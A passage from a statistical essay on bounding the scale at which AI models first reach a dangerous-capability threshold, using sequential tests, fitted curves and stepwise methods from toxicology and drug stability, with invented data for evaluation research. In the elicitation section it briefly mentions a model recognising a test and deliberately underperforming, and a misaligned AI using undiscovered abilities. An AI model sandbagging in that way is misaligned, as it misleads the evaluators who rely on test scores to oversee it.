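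Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a true score of 20% from a comfortably safe 10%, with a 5% error rate in each direction. After every attempt, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the true score is 10% by their probability if it is 20%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, and each success multiplies it by 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 / 0.05), the tester stops and rules out that the model has reached the threshold. If it falls to 1/19, the tester stops and declines to clear the model.

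In this example, the test clears a model after 25 straight failures, and each success adds about six to the number of failures required. A model with a true score of 10% takes about 75 attempts on average, while a fixed test with the same two error rates needs about 135. Models near 15% take longest, a little over 100 on average. Needing fewer attempts is useful when each one is expensive and takes an AI agent hours.

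The stopping rule has to be in place before the first attempt. A tester who instead computes the ordinary 95% upper limit after 50, 100, 150 and 200 attempts, and stops at the first favourable one, will wrongly clear a model exactly at the threshold about 10% of the time. The attempts also still have to be independent, so a sequential test that repeats the same few tasks inherits the clustering problem. (Testing a series of successive models raises a similar problem of repeated chances for error.)

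### Weak elicitation

So far, the upper limit has described what a model does under the stated test conditions, but people usually want to know what it could do with someone else's tools and prompts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests cannot establish upper limits on capability at all. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers' elicitation was poor. Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and attempts used to bring out what a model can do, and there is no principled method for telling whether it is as good as it could be.

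On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and organises its work. The success rate rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. No confidence limit around the original 5% would have come near 71%, because the 5% was a fairly accurate measurement of what the model could do with the weaker scaffolding.

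A gain of that size would be much larger than any sampling error in the invented data. The smallest model, at 23.0, has a measured score of 2%, and fourteen times that is 28%. But the example involves a 2024 model and a weak starting setup, so it isn't a good estimate of what better elicitation would add today. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that later models, trained to work as agents, may need less scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain. Under-elicitation is still a problem, however. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a July meeting convened by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists evaluations run at a fraction of real deployment compute among the field's current weaknesses.

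The objection is right about capability in the unrestricted sense. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a similar case against using behavioural tests to verify that catastrophic capabilities are bounded. Upper score limits are still useful because they rule out luck as the explanation for a low score, which a developer needs to do to make any case for safety.

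Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluation for misuse would in principle only need to elicit more capability from the model than any attacker could. Developers have some advantages over attackers because they can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task and test versions without safety training. These advantages disappear if attackers obtain the model's weights, and a developer may not match a well-resourced state in any case. Eliciting more than attackers can is also not enough if a misaligned AI system acts on its own, because it could use abilities that no human evaluator has found.

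A practical response is to leave a margin for better elicitation. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that claims of inability need a large safety margin because it is hard to rule out that later scaffolding will make a model dangerous. The margin can be measured from the upper limit on a model's score. For the model at 24.0, the upper limit is 15.3%, which would reach the threshold if better elicitation multiplied the score by 1.3. For the model at 23.0, with 4 successes, the upper limit is 4.5%, and the multiplier would have to be 4.4. A developer should state the factor it is allowing for and explain why it is large enough.

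That explanation needs evidence that the elicitation works. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a positive control, which means measuring how often the procedure brings out the capability in a reference model known to have it. Testers also need to know how often the procedure seems to succeed on acceptably safe models. Suppose a team of experts gets a dangerous result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails on a new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.90) = 9. If the team instead gets such results from 85% of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A hundred prompts, each adapted to the last answer, count as one trial in this calculation because they belong to a single campaign.

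The 90% is an estimate. If the testers succeeded in 18 of 20 independent campaigns against the reference model, the exact lower limit is 72%, and using that figure cuts the factor of 9 to about 3. Capabilities may also be harder to elicit from the new model than from the reference model, especially if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

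## Bounds from a fitted curve

Two hundred attempts per model are too few to tell which side of the threshold the models at 24.5 and 25.0 are on. A curve fitted to all seven models uses all 1,400 attempts, so it can locate the crossing much more precisely. This requires assuming that the true scores follow a curve of a particular shape.

People normally use a fitted curve to predict the score at a given scale. Statisticians use the term inverse estimation for the reverse, finding the scale that gives a chosen score, here 20%. The analyst fits the curve, solves for the scale where it equals the threshold c, and calculates how far noise in the scores could have shifted that solution.

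### Fitting the curve and solving for the crossing

A success rate has to stay between 0 and 1, which a straight line through the scores will not do for long. The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to the log-odds of success instead:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(x − 24.5),

where p is the true score at scale x. Measuring scale from 24.5 makes a the log-odds at that point, and b is the slope. Maximum likelihood chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. For the invented data they are a = −1.716 and b = 1.139, with standard errors of 0.088 and 0.087.

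A success rate of 20% has log-odds of ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386. Setting the line equal to this value gives

x = 24.5 + (−1.386 + 1.716) / 1.139 = 24.79.

The fitted curve therefore crosses the threshold a little over halfway between the models at 24.5 and 25.0.

### Carrying the uncertainty over to the scale

If ℓ is the log-odds of the threshold and d is the distance x − 24.5, the estimated crossing is the ratio d = (ℓ − a) / b. Both a and b are uncertain, and four common methods turn that uncertainty into bounds.

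The delta method treats the ratio as if it changed in a straight line with small errors in a and b. This gives

Var(d) ≈ (V_a + 2d·V_ab + d²·V_b) / b²,

where V_a and V_b are the variances of the two estimates and V_ab is their covariance. The numerator is the variance of the fitted log-odds at the crossing, so the formula amounts to dividing the error in the curve's height by its slope. In the invented data, the fitted score at the crossing has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and the curve there rises by about 18 points per unit of scale. Dividing one by the other gives a standard error of 0.067 for the crossing. The 90% interval is 24.79 ± 1.645 × 0.067, or 24.68 to 24.90. Its two ends are a 95% lower bound and a 95% upper bound on the first crossing.

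Fieller's method, which the statistician Edgar Fieller developed from the 1930s on, avoids the straight-line approximation. It takes each scale in turn, tests whether the fitted value there differs significantly from the threshold, and keeps every scale where it does not:

(a + b·d − ℓ)² ≤ q²(V_a + 2d·V_ab + d²·V_b), with q = 1.645 for 90% coverage.

The true line equals ℓ at the true crossing by definition, so the test wrongly rejects that scale only 10% of the time. For the invented data, the method keeps the scales from 24.67 to 24.90.

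Pointwise confidence limits are enough here because a line crosses the threshold only once, although locating a first crossing generally requires simultaneous limits. If the true curve is a line, the confidence set misses the crossing only when the test at the crossing scale wrongly rejects that scale. This argument fails if the true curve can fall as scale increases.

Profile likelihood is similar but doesn't assume that the estimates of a and b are normally distributed. For each candidate scale, the analyst forces the curve to pass through 20% there, refits the slope, and measures how much the log-likelihood falls. The 90% set contains the scales for which twice this fall is at most 2.71. On the invented data, the ends of this set agree with Fieller's to within 0.01. Profile likelihood is the better default for small counts, and it gives the same answer whether one measures scale in compute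 or in its logarithm.

The bootstrap simulates new counts for all seven models from the fitted curve, refits the curve, solves for the crossing, and repeats this thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated crossings are the bounds. With 1,400 attempts, they should be close to those from the other methods. The bootstrap is more useful when attempts are not independent. If all seven models tried the same 20 tasks, it can resample whole tasks, so that the bounds include the error shared by all the models when the set of tasks is unusually easy.

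Resampling attempts within each model gives an interval that includes sampling noise but not variation between training runs. Resampling whole models would include that variation, but with only seven models, about 9% of the resamples would contain neither the model at 24.5 nor the one at 25.0.

### When the slope is not established

The methods give similar bounds on the full data because the slope is 13 standard errors from zero. With fewer models, the bounds differ sharply. The table below uses the invented data again, with the normal approximation throughout, which is rough for the model with four successes.

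| Models used (invented data) | Estimated crossing | Delta method, 90% | Fieller's method, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 24.79 | 24.68 to 24.90 | 24.67 to 24.90 |
| 23.0 and 23.5 only | 24.32 | 23.29 to 25.36 | every scale from 23.80 up, and every scale below about 0.5 |
| 24.5 and 25.0 only | 24.62 | 24.18 to 25.06 | every scale |

The two smallest models scored 2% and 5%. The slope between them is 1.58 standard errors from zero, so a flat curve is compatible with the data at this confidence level. A flat curve at 3% or 4% never reaches 20%, so the data don't support any finite upper bound on the crossing.

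The lower piece of the set has the same cause. If the slope could be zero, it could also be slightly negative, and a slowly falling curve would have been above 20% at some very small scale. A scale of 0.5 would mean a training run of about three arithmetic operations. If we assume that scores rise with scale, we can discard this piece. The remaining half-line supports only the claim that the crossing is at 23.80 or above.

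Profile likelihood does slightly better with these two models. It narrowly excludes a flat curve, so it gives an upper bound, but that bound is a scale well above 100, which is too high to be useful to a developer.

With only the models at 24.5 and 25.0, Fieller's method rules out no part of the axis. Both scores are close to the threshold, so a flat curve at exactly 20% fits the data, and such a curve cannot be used to locate a crossing. The delta method still gives an interval of 24.18 to 25.06, but the fitted line falls from 21% to 17%, so the interval surrounds a point where the curve drops below the threshold.

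*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) explains the possible shapes of the confidence set with a picture. The horizontal axis shows the denominator of the ratio (here the slope b), and the vertical axis shows the numerator (ℓ − a). The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (b, ℓ − a). An ellipse around this point shows the uncertainty in both coordinates, and two lines from the origin are tangent to the ellipse. The confidence set contains every ratio in the wedge between these tangents.

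If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, the slope is significantly different from zero and the set is a bounded interval. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the wedge contains the vertical axis and the set splits into two unbounded pieces. If the ellipse contains the origin, there are no tangents and every ratio is possible. The construction gives a half-line only when the ellipse just touches the axis, so in practice half-lines come from ruling out falling curves. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that the construction coincides with Fieller's and has exact coverage for normally distributed measurements. For success counts, the coverage is approximate.

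Von Luxburg and Franz cite several proofs that any method for ratios that never gives an unbounded set will, in some situations, fall arbitrarily far short of its stated coverage. The delta method has this problem because it always gives a bounded set. An unbounded answer therefore doesn't mean that a method has failed, although people often treat it that way.

A developer can also lose coverage by publishing only the bounded intervals. *Ratios* (2007), a short guide to confidence limits, points out that unbounded sets count towards a method's overall success rate. Suppose a 90% method returns the whole axis in 40% of applications. Those sets always contain the crossing, so the misses, which are 10% of all applications, all occur among the other 60%. About 17% of the bounded intervals are therefore wrong. A developer who tests too few models to establish a slope should publish the unbounded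 set.

### When the curve does not fit

The interval of 24.68 to 24.90 leaves out the model at 24.5, which scored 21%. Comparing the fitted curve with the measured scores shows why:

| Scale | Measured score (invented) | Fitted score | Contribution to chi-square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.0 | 2% | 3.2% | 0.9 |
| 23.5 | 5% | 5.4% | 0.1 |
| 24.0 | 11% | 9.2% | 0.7 |
| 24.5 | 21% | 15.2% | 5.1 |
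| 25.0 | 17% | 24.1% | 5.5 |
| 25.5 | 35% | 36.0% | 0.1 |
| 26.0 | 52% | 49.8% | 0.4 |

The last column divides each squared gap between measured and fitted score by the variance that sampling noise alone would produce. The total is 12.8. Seven scores minus two estimated parameters leave 5 degrees of freedom, so if the curve were correct, the expected total would be about 5, and a total of 12.8 or more would occur about one time in forty. Nearly all of the 12.8 comes from the two models on either side of the estimated crossing.

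The curve's 90% limits at 24.5 are 13.5% and 17.2%. The limits from that model's 200 attempts alone are 16.4% and 26.3%. These ranges barely overlap, and only the second includes the threshold.

A common adjustment is to assume that true scores scatter around the curve and to estimate the scatter from the misfit. This multiplies the variance by 12.8 / 5 = 2.56 and the standard error by 1.60. Since five degrees of freedom give only a rough estimate of scatter, the multiplier on the standard error also rises from 1.645 to 2.015, the corresponding value of Student's t distribution. The delta-method interval widens to 24.57 to 25.01 and Fieller's to 24.55 to 24.99, but both still exclude the model at 24.5.

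The cause of the misfit determines whether this adjustment is right. If each model made ten attempts at each of 20 tasks and the design effect is 3.7, sampling noise is larger than the chi-square calculation assumed. Dividing 12.8 by 3.7 gives 3.5, which is no sign of misfit. The wider interval is then about right, provided each model had its own tasks. If all the models shared 20 tasks, an easy set would raise every score together, and the gaps around the curve would not reveal it.

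If training runs vary by chance, the adjusted interval estimates where the average curve crosses the threshold. A particular model can be above the threshold while the average at its scale is below it. If capability really dips between 24.5 and 25.0, the logistic line has the wrong shape, and widening the interval around its crossing doesn't correct that. The first crossing could then be below 24.5.

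A more flexible smooth curve doesn't help either. Adding a squared term to the line reduces the chi-square by about 0.01 and moves the crossing by less than 0.01.

A developer who applies safeguards only at or above the lower bound would leave the model at 24.5 without them, whether the bound is 24.68 or 24.55. Yet that model scored 21%, the highest of the five smallest models, and the upper limit on its score is 26.3%.

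A safer rule is to clear a model only if its scale is below the lower bound and its own upper score limit is below the threshold. On the invented data, this rule clears only the models at 23.0, 23.5 and 24.0.

### Extending a straight line to the threshold

Some analysts extend a straight line from a single reference point instead of following the curve. At 24.0, the fitted curve has a score of 9.2% and a slope of 9.5 points per unit of scale. A line with that slope takes another 1.13 units to reach 20%, which puts the crossing at 25.13. The curve itself reaches 20% at 24.79, with less than half the compute.

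Hait works out in a September 2026 paper how large such errors can be. Let g be the gap between the score at the reference point and the threshold, s the slope there, and k the curvature (the second derivative). The straight line reaches the threshold after a distance of g / s. Allowing for curvature multiplies that distance by

2 / (1 + √(1 − u)), where u = −2kg / s².

For the invented data at 24.0, u is −2.09 and the multiplier is 0.72. This moves the crossing from 25.13 to 24.82, close to the curve's 24.79. The small difference remains because the formula ignores changes in the curvature.

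The multiplier always lies between 0 and 2. A straight line can therefore place the crossing too near by at most a factor of two, but it can place it too far away by any factor. It places the crossing too far away when the curve bends upwards on its way to the threshold, as a logistic curve does below 50%. This is the more dangerous error for capability tests because it makes capable models look safe, and it can occur even when every reported standard error is correct. In Hait's example, a logistic dose-response curve with a 10% target, the straight line overstates the permissible dose by 45%.

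A line fitted to all the raw scores can err in the opposite direction. For the seven invented scores, an ordinary least-squares line crosses 20% at 24.47 and predicts a score of −3% at 23.0.

Analysts often test for curvature and keep the straight line if they find none. Hait objects that tests on small samples rarely detect curvature even when it matters. He proposes instead that the analyst choose a tolerance, such as 10%, and accept the straight-line crossing only if the data rule out a larger displacement. In simulations where the true relationship was straight, this test accepted the line in 0.3% of samples with 100 observations, 76% with 500 and nearly all with 2,000.

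His simulations also show that a significant slope does not always make the intervals reliable. In one setting with a shallow slope and 2,000 observations, the slope was typically almost four standard errors from zero, but nominal 95% intervals for the displacement contained the true value only 53% of the time, and in half the samples the estimated curve had no crossing. The displacement is more sensitive to the slope than the crossing is, so these figures don't apply directly to crossings. Still, anyone who bootstraps a crossing should report how many resamples had no crossing. Hait recommends solving a fitted nonlinear curve directly wherever one is available, which is nearly always the case for success rates.

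### How toxicologists choose a curve

Toxicologists use bounds of this kind. They fit a curve to animal data and solve for the benchmark dose, which is the dose that raises risk by a chosen amount, such as 10%. Regulators then start from the lower confidence limit on that dose when they set a safe exposure.

The older practice was to use the highest tested dose with no statistically significant effect. This favors small studies, because an effect is harder to detect with fewer animals. AI tests would have the same problem. In the invented data, with 200 attempts per model, the largest model whose score is not significantly above 20% is the one at 25.0. With 20 attempts and similar scores, it would be the one at 25.5. The lower bound from the fitted curve would instead fall from 24.68 to about 24.44, which is the safe direction. In *Update: use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*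 (2017), the European Food Safety Authority's scientific committee reaffirmed that the benchmark dose is the more advanced method.

The committee also recommended model averaging as the preferred way to calculate it. Several curves may fit the same data about equally well and still give different doses, so choosing one of them understates the uncertainty. Model averaging fits them all and weights each result by how well its curve fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026) describes a parallel Bayesian approach. A Bayesian analysis treats the benchmark dose as uncertain, so it can give the probability that the dose exceeds a given value. That probability depends on the prior assumptions as well as the data.

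Averaging changes little in the invented data. A complementary log-log curve, an S-curve that approaches 100% more abruptly than it leaves 0%, fits about as well as the logistic and crosses the threshold at 24.83. Weighting the two by fit gives 24.81. But both curves miss the scores at 24.5 and 25.0 in the same way, and averaging cannot correct an error that all the candidates share. For example, if every candidate rises smoothly, averaging them cannot account for a dip.

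### How drug regulators choose a curve

The shelf-life rule compares a confidence limit around the fitted line with the specification, which is the same calculation as finding the lower end of Fieller's set. FDA's 2004 guidance allows a straight line for certain attributes because their chemistry suggests a constant rate of change. Analysts may use a logarithmic scale or a nonlinear curve if it fits the data better, and they can test the fit within the period they observed. The guidance limits how far a shelf life may extend beyond that period.

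FDA is stricter about combining batches. Pooling several batches gives narrower limits and usually a longer shelf life, so manufacturers have an incentive to pool. Under the guidance, they first test whether the batches share a slope and a starting value, using a significance level of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. The higher level compensates for the low power of small studies to detect differences. If the slopes differ, the shortest shelf life among the batches applies to all of them.

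AI developers could adopt both rules. Before pooling two families of models, a developer would have to test for a difference between them at the 0.25 level and, if it found one, use the lower of the two bounds. The 0.25 level would also suit tests of whether a curve fits. The logistic line fails on the invented data at both this level and the usual 0.05 level, with a p-value of about 0.025.

Even with an agreed curve, a technical setting can decide the outcome. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (Karl, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) examines models that treat batches as random draws from a larger population. The confidence limits depend on the degrees of freedom, which standard software can approximate in several ways. In the paper's worked example, one method gave 1 degree of freedom and another gave 111 for the same batch,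 month and fitted model, so the multiplier on the standard error was 6.31 with the first and 1.66 with the second. A product whose measurements were well inside the specification could fail with the first method and pass with the second.

Karl and colleagues recommend the method that gave 111 because it stays stable when the estimated variation between batches is close to zero. They note that the draft international guideline on stability testing did not specify which method to use, which left analysts with their software's default. ICH, the body responsible for the guideline, adopted the final version in November 2026, according to a notice on GMP-Verlag's *ICH* news page.

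The adjusted interval for the invented data also depends on the choice of multiplier. With the normal multiplier of 1.645 instead of 2.015, its lower bound would be 24.61 rather than 24.57. This difference is small, but a model at 24.6 would need safeguards with the 2.015 multiplier and not with the normal one. A developer should therefore fix the multiplier in the testing plan, along with the curve and the test of fit.

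## Bounds from the tested models alone

Assuming a shape for the capability curve risks excluding the model at 24.5, as the logistic line does. A tester can avoid that assumption by using only each model's own 200 attempts.

Without a curve, the tester can only look for the first tested model whose true score is at least c. Let T be that model's scale, or infinity if every tested model's true score is below c. The true scores may rise and fall in any pattern.

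The bounds on T use the exact score limits for single models. A model's upper limit is below 20% if it has 30 or fewer successes, and its lower limit is at or above 20% if it has 50 or more.

### The lower bound needs no correction

The lower bound L is the scale of the first model whose upper score limit reaches c. The models at 23.0, 23.5 and 24.0 had 4, 10 and 22 successes, so their upper limits are all below 20%. The model at 24.5 had 42, so L is 24.5.

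L exceeds T at most 5% of the time. The model at T has a true score of at least c. If its upper limit is no lower than its true score, that limit is also at least c, so the search stops at T or earlier. L can therefore exceed T only if the upper limit at T is below the true score, and a single 95% limit is too low at most 5% of the time.

Nobody knows which model is at T, but the true scores determine it before testing starts, so the proof involves one fixed model. Errors in the other six limits cannot push L above T, so pointwise limits are enough.

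The proof doesn't require independent errors across models, so L would still have 95% coverage if all seven models attempted the same 20 tasks. But each model's own limit must still allow for repeated attempts at the same task. With a design effect of 3.7, the tester can no longer rule out the model at 24.0, and L drops to 24.0.

L also remains valid when a developer recomputes it after each new, larger model. The chance that any published value exceeds T stays at or below 5%, because this can happen only if the limit fails at one particular model, the same model each time.

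Toxicologists can find safe doses in the same way. Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, test doses from the lowest upwards. They declare a dose safe if its confidence interval stays within a set tolerance of the placebo, and they stop at the first dose that fails. Before testing any dose, they check that the experiment can detect a positive control, a treatment with a known effect. If it can't, they declare no dose safe. An AI tester could likewise start with a positive control for elicitation without raising the error rate.

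Doing without a correction can change the conclusion. Hsu and Berger reanalyse spleen weights from a rat study of growth hormone, using their own tolerance of 25. Their stepwise intervals for the three oral doses extend 20.03 from the placebo, which is within the tolerance, so all three doses count as equivalent to it. The usual simultaneous intervals extend as far as 29.11, and none of the doses counts as equivalent.

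### Why the same search fails for the upper bound

An upper bound set at the first model whose lower score limit is at or above c doesn't have 95% coverage because, as with the first measured crossing, any model smaller than T can pass by luck. In the invented data, this bound is at 25.5, where the model has 70 successes. A model with a true score just under 20% has a 4.9% chance of 50 or more successes, so if six such models come before T, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

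The search for L stops at the first model it cannot rule out, but the search for this upper bound continues past each failure until a model passes, so every extra model adds to the risk.

Berger and Boos (1997), in *Confidence Limits for the Onset and Duration of Treatment Effect*, calculate the size of this problem for drug trials, where onset is the first time at which the average response exceeds a threshold. They consider 24 time points with no real effect at any of them and test each at the 2.5% level. If the tests are independent, taking the first significant result as the onset gives a false onset 45.5% of the time. When they simulated measurements with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring times, the figure was 24.3%. Requiring two significant results in a row reduced it to 8.2%, still above their 5% target.

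Simultaneous lower limits solve the problem. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the seven models gives each 0.71%, so a model needs 55 successes to pass instead of 50. The model at 25.5 still passes, so the upper bound is 25.5.

### Testing from the largest model downwards

A tester can avoid even this correction by starting with the largest model and working down. The tester checks whether each model's lower limit is at or above c and stops at the first model that fails. The upper bound U is the scale of the last model that passed. In the invented data, the model at 26.0 passes with 104 successes, the one at 25.5 passes with 70, and the one at 25.0 fails with 34, so U is 25.5.

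To prove this, let M be the largest tested model whose true score is below c. The search must pass M before it can reach any smaller model, so it can pass a model below the threshold only if M's lower limit exceeds M's true score. This happens at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, every model that passed has a true score of at least c, and T is at or below U. If no tested model has a true score below c, the search cannot make this error.

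With 95% confidence, every tested model from U upwards is at the threshold. So U is an upper bound on both T and the first tested model from which all later ones are at the threshold.

The method comes from research on the minimum effective dose, the lowest dose of a drug that beats a placebo by a clinically meaningful margin. Hsu and Berger prove that a series of tests needs no correction for multiple testing if the researcher fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure. The result holds however the tests depend on one another. They apply it to an experiment with ten groups of six animals and a margin of 7. Testing from the highest dose down, they find that every dose of 2.0 mg/kg or more is effective. Two standard methods that do make the correction establish an effect only at 2.5 mg/kg and above.

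Wang (2010), in *On Construction of the Smallest One-Sided Confidence Interval*, adapts the method to success counts and proves that it controls the error rate without assuming that success rates rise with dose. In a drug trial, researchers must also estimate the placebo group's success rate, so Wang constructs a limit for the difference between two proportions. An AI threshold is a fixed number, so a lower limit on the model's success rate is enough.

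Failing the test is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold, because a model with a true score of 22% falls short of 50 successes about 83% of the time. In Wang's version, a researcher whose highest dose fails concludes that no effective dose exists, which is too strong for the same reason. U is only an upper bound on T, so a developer who used it as an estimate would clear the models at 24.5 and 25.0, although either could be at the threshold.

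Starting from the largest model works badly if that model isn't the most capable. Suppose the model at 26.0 had succeeded only 45 times, perhaps because its safety training made it refuse some tasks. The search would have stopped at that model and given no upper bound, despite the 70 successes at 25.5. Simultaneous limits would still have given an upper bound of 25.5. Hsu and Berger advise against the method where the response may rise and then fall, though its error rate stays controlled.

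Berger and Boos instead start at a point where the researcher expects the curve to be well above the threshold, and test outwards from there. The researcher must choose that point before seeing the data. In case one point is a poor choice, the researcher can start from several and divide the error rate among them. For an upper bound, using all seven models as starting points gives the same procedure as the 55-success rule.

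Some other tests gain power by combining results from neighbouring doses, but they can fail badly when the response falls at higher doses. Hsu and Berger simulated a response that climbs to 8 at the second-highest dose and drops to 2 at the highest. A dose needed a response of 2.5 to count as effective, so any claim that a dose and all higher ones work was wrong. Three of the five methods they compared produced such claims far too often. One was Williams' test, which uses isotonic regression to fit a response that never decreases as the dose rises. The fit averages the poor result at the top dose with the very good one just below it, so the top dose looks effective too.

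Assuming a rising trend can still help if the assumption is true. Wang and Peng (2007), in *An Algorithm to Estimate Monotone Normal Means*, use it to build a test that starts from the lowest dose. With equal group sizes, their test is more powerful than Hsu and Berger's when even the lowest dose is effective. The equivalent for AI models is that the smallest tested model is already at the threshold, which a developer would especially want to detect. However, the test's error guarantee depends on the trend actually rising.

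Unlike L, U does not remain valid when it is updated repeatedly. Each new, larger model goes to the front of the order, so while the models are still below the threshold, a developer who repeats the search after every release risks a false alarm each time, with a probability of up to 5%.

### The two bounds together

The lower bound of 24.5 and the upper bound of 25.5 leave three candidates for T, the models at 24.5, 25.0 and 25.5. Each bound fails at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time. A tester who wants both to hold at least 95% of the time can allow each bound a 2.5% failure rate. The cut-offs then move from 30 and 50 successes to 28 and 52, but the candidates stay the same.

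A tester can also remove candidates from the middle of the set. If the model at 25.0 had succeeded only 25 times, its upper limit would be below 20%, and it could not plausibly be the first model at the threshold. Removing it would not reduce the joint confidence level. The removal is a mistake only if that model is the one at T and its true success rate is above its upper limit, and the 5% error probability allowed for the lower bound already includes that case.

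The three candidates span a factor of ten in compute, compared with a factor of 1.7 for the interval from the logistic line. Some of the extra width comes from dropping the curve, and the rest comes from the spacing of the models, since no method can place T between two tested scales. The wider set does include the model at 24.5.

### Bounds that hold for every threshold

So far the tester has had to fix c before testing. Limits that hold simultaneously for all seven models remove that requirement. For 95% confidence, the fourteen limits share the 5% equally, which gives each an error rate of 0.36%:

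| Scale | Successes in 200 (invented) | Simultaneous lower limit | Simultaneous upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.0 | 4 | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| 23.5 | 10 | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| 24.0 | 22 | 5.9% | 18.2% |
| 24.5 | 42 | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| 25.0 | 34 | 10.5% | 25.2% |
| 25.5 | 70 | 26.2% | 44.6% |
| 26.0 | 104 | 42.3% | 61.6% |

The level set contains the models that are truly at or above a given threshold c. The inner set contains the models whose lower limits are at or above c, and the outer set contains the models whose upper limits are at or above c. If all the limits hold, every model in the inner set is in the level set, and every model in the level set is in the outer set. The smallest model in the level set is the one at T, so the smallest model in the outer set gives a lower bound on T, and the smallest in the inner set gives an upper bound.

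| Threshold | Lower bound (smallest model in the outer set) | Upper bound (smallest model in the inner set) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 22% | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 30% | 25.5 | 26.0 |

All four rows, and the rows for any other thresholds, hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The limits don't depend on c, so if they are right, the sorting is right at every threshold. Conversely, if one model's lower limit is above its true score, setting c equal to that limit puts the model in the inner set when it doesn't belong there. A similar argument works for the upper limits. Ren and colleagues prove in general that the chance of correct inner and outer sets at all thresholds equals the coverage of the simultaneous limits. Their result applies to a short list of models as well as to a continuous scale, and it doesn't require large samples.

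This protects a reader against a developer who changes the threshold after seeing the scores. Raising it from 20% to 22% changes the first measured crossing but does not change either bound.

This protection makes the bounds more cautious than a single threshold requires. At a 20% threshold, a model needs 57 successes to enter the inner set, compared with 50 in the stepwise search. When Ren and colleagues checked only five thresholds in two simulations, sets built from 95% limits were right about 98% of the time. A developer that has registered its threshold with an outsider before testing gains little from the extra caution and can use the stepwise bounds.

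A tester can also take inner and outer sets from simultaneous limits around a fitted curve, as in *Confidence Sets for a level set in linear regression*. This fills the gaps between observations but requires assuming the curve's shape. In one example, the paper fits a fourth-degree polynomial to 35 observations to find the birth weights at which infant mortality is at least 1%. The 95% inner set ends at 2.42 kilograms and the outer set at 2.84, so the mortality rate crosses 1% between those weights.

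The method extends approximately to logistic curves. On the invented data, 95% simultaneous limits around the logistic line put the first crossing between 24.61 and 24.95, slightly wider than the 24.67 to 24.90 from Fieller's method. The wider interval protects against a moved threshold, but it still excludes the model at 24.5.

### The gaps between tested models

These bounds apply to T, the scale of a tested model, not to τ, where the capability curve first crosses the threshold. The upper bound also holds for τ without further assumptions, because if some tested model at or below 25.5 is at the threshold, the curve has reached it by 25.5.

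Without an assumption about the curve between the tested models, the data provide no lower bound on τ. The true score could rise above 20% at scale 23.7 and fall back below that by 24.0, and tests at 23.5 and 24.0 would not detect it.

Berger and Boos face the same gap when they claim that a drug's effect lasts throughout an interval. They assume the measurement times are close enough together for any dip below the threshold to show up at one of them. This is reasonable for blood samples taken every half hour or hour, but harder to defend for AI models half a unit apart on the scale, because they differ threefold in compute and may also differ in training data and methods.

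A developer could instead assume that the true score never falls as scale increases. Ruling out the model at 24.0 then rules out every smaller scale, so τ is above 24.0. The curve may cross the threshold between 24.0 and the next model at 24.5, so the lower bound can't be raised to 24.5. The lower bound of 24.0 and the upper bound of 25.5 differ by a factor of about thirty in compute.

A weaker assumption is that the score can fall by any amount but rise by at most s percentage points per unit of scale. The tester draws a line with slope s from each model's upper score limit to the scale of the next model. The lower bound on τ is the first scale at which one of these lines reaches c. Ordinary 95% limits are enough, because the bound can be too high only if the upper limit is below the true score at one fixed model, the largest one tested at or below τ. The method covers only scales of 23.0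 and above, because no smaller model was tested.

The bound depends heavily on the cap. The upper limits at 23.0, 23.5 and 24.0 are 4.5%, 8.3% and 15.3%. With a cap of 20 points per unit, the lines from the two smallest models reach only 14.5% and 18.3% by the next model, and the line from 24.0 reaches 20% at about 24.2. With a cap of 40 points, the line from the smallest model reaches 20% at about 23.4, roughly a sixth of the compute. The lower cap would be hard to justify because the measured score rises from 17% to 35% between 25.0 and 25.5, a rate of 36 points per unit.

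## Scores that rise, fall and rise again

In the invented data, the measured score falls from 21% at scale 24.5 to 17% at scale 25.0. The bounds from the tested models hold whatever caused this dip, but they leave three candidates for the first model to reach the threshold. Most ways of narrowing these down assume that the dip is noise.

### Is the dip larger than noise?

A two-sample test calculates how often two models with the same true score would differ by this much. Together, the models at 24.5 and 25.0 had 76 successes in 400 attempts, or 19%. If both had a true score of 19%, the difference between their measured scores would have a standard error of

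√(0.19 × 0.81 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 3.9 percentage points.

The observed drop of 4 points is 1.02 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time by a normal approximation, or 19% by Fisher's exact test, so neither test establishes a dip. For the exact test to establish one at the 5% level, the model at 25.0 would have needed 28 successes or fewer, and it had 34.

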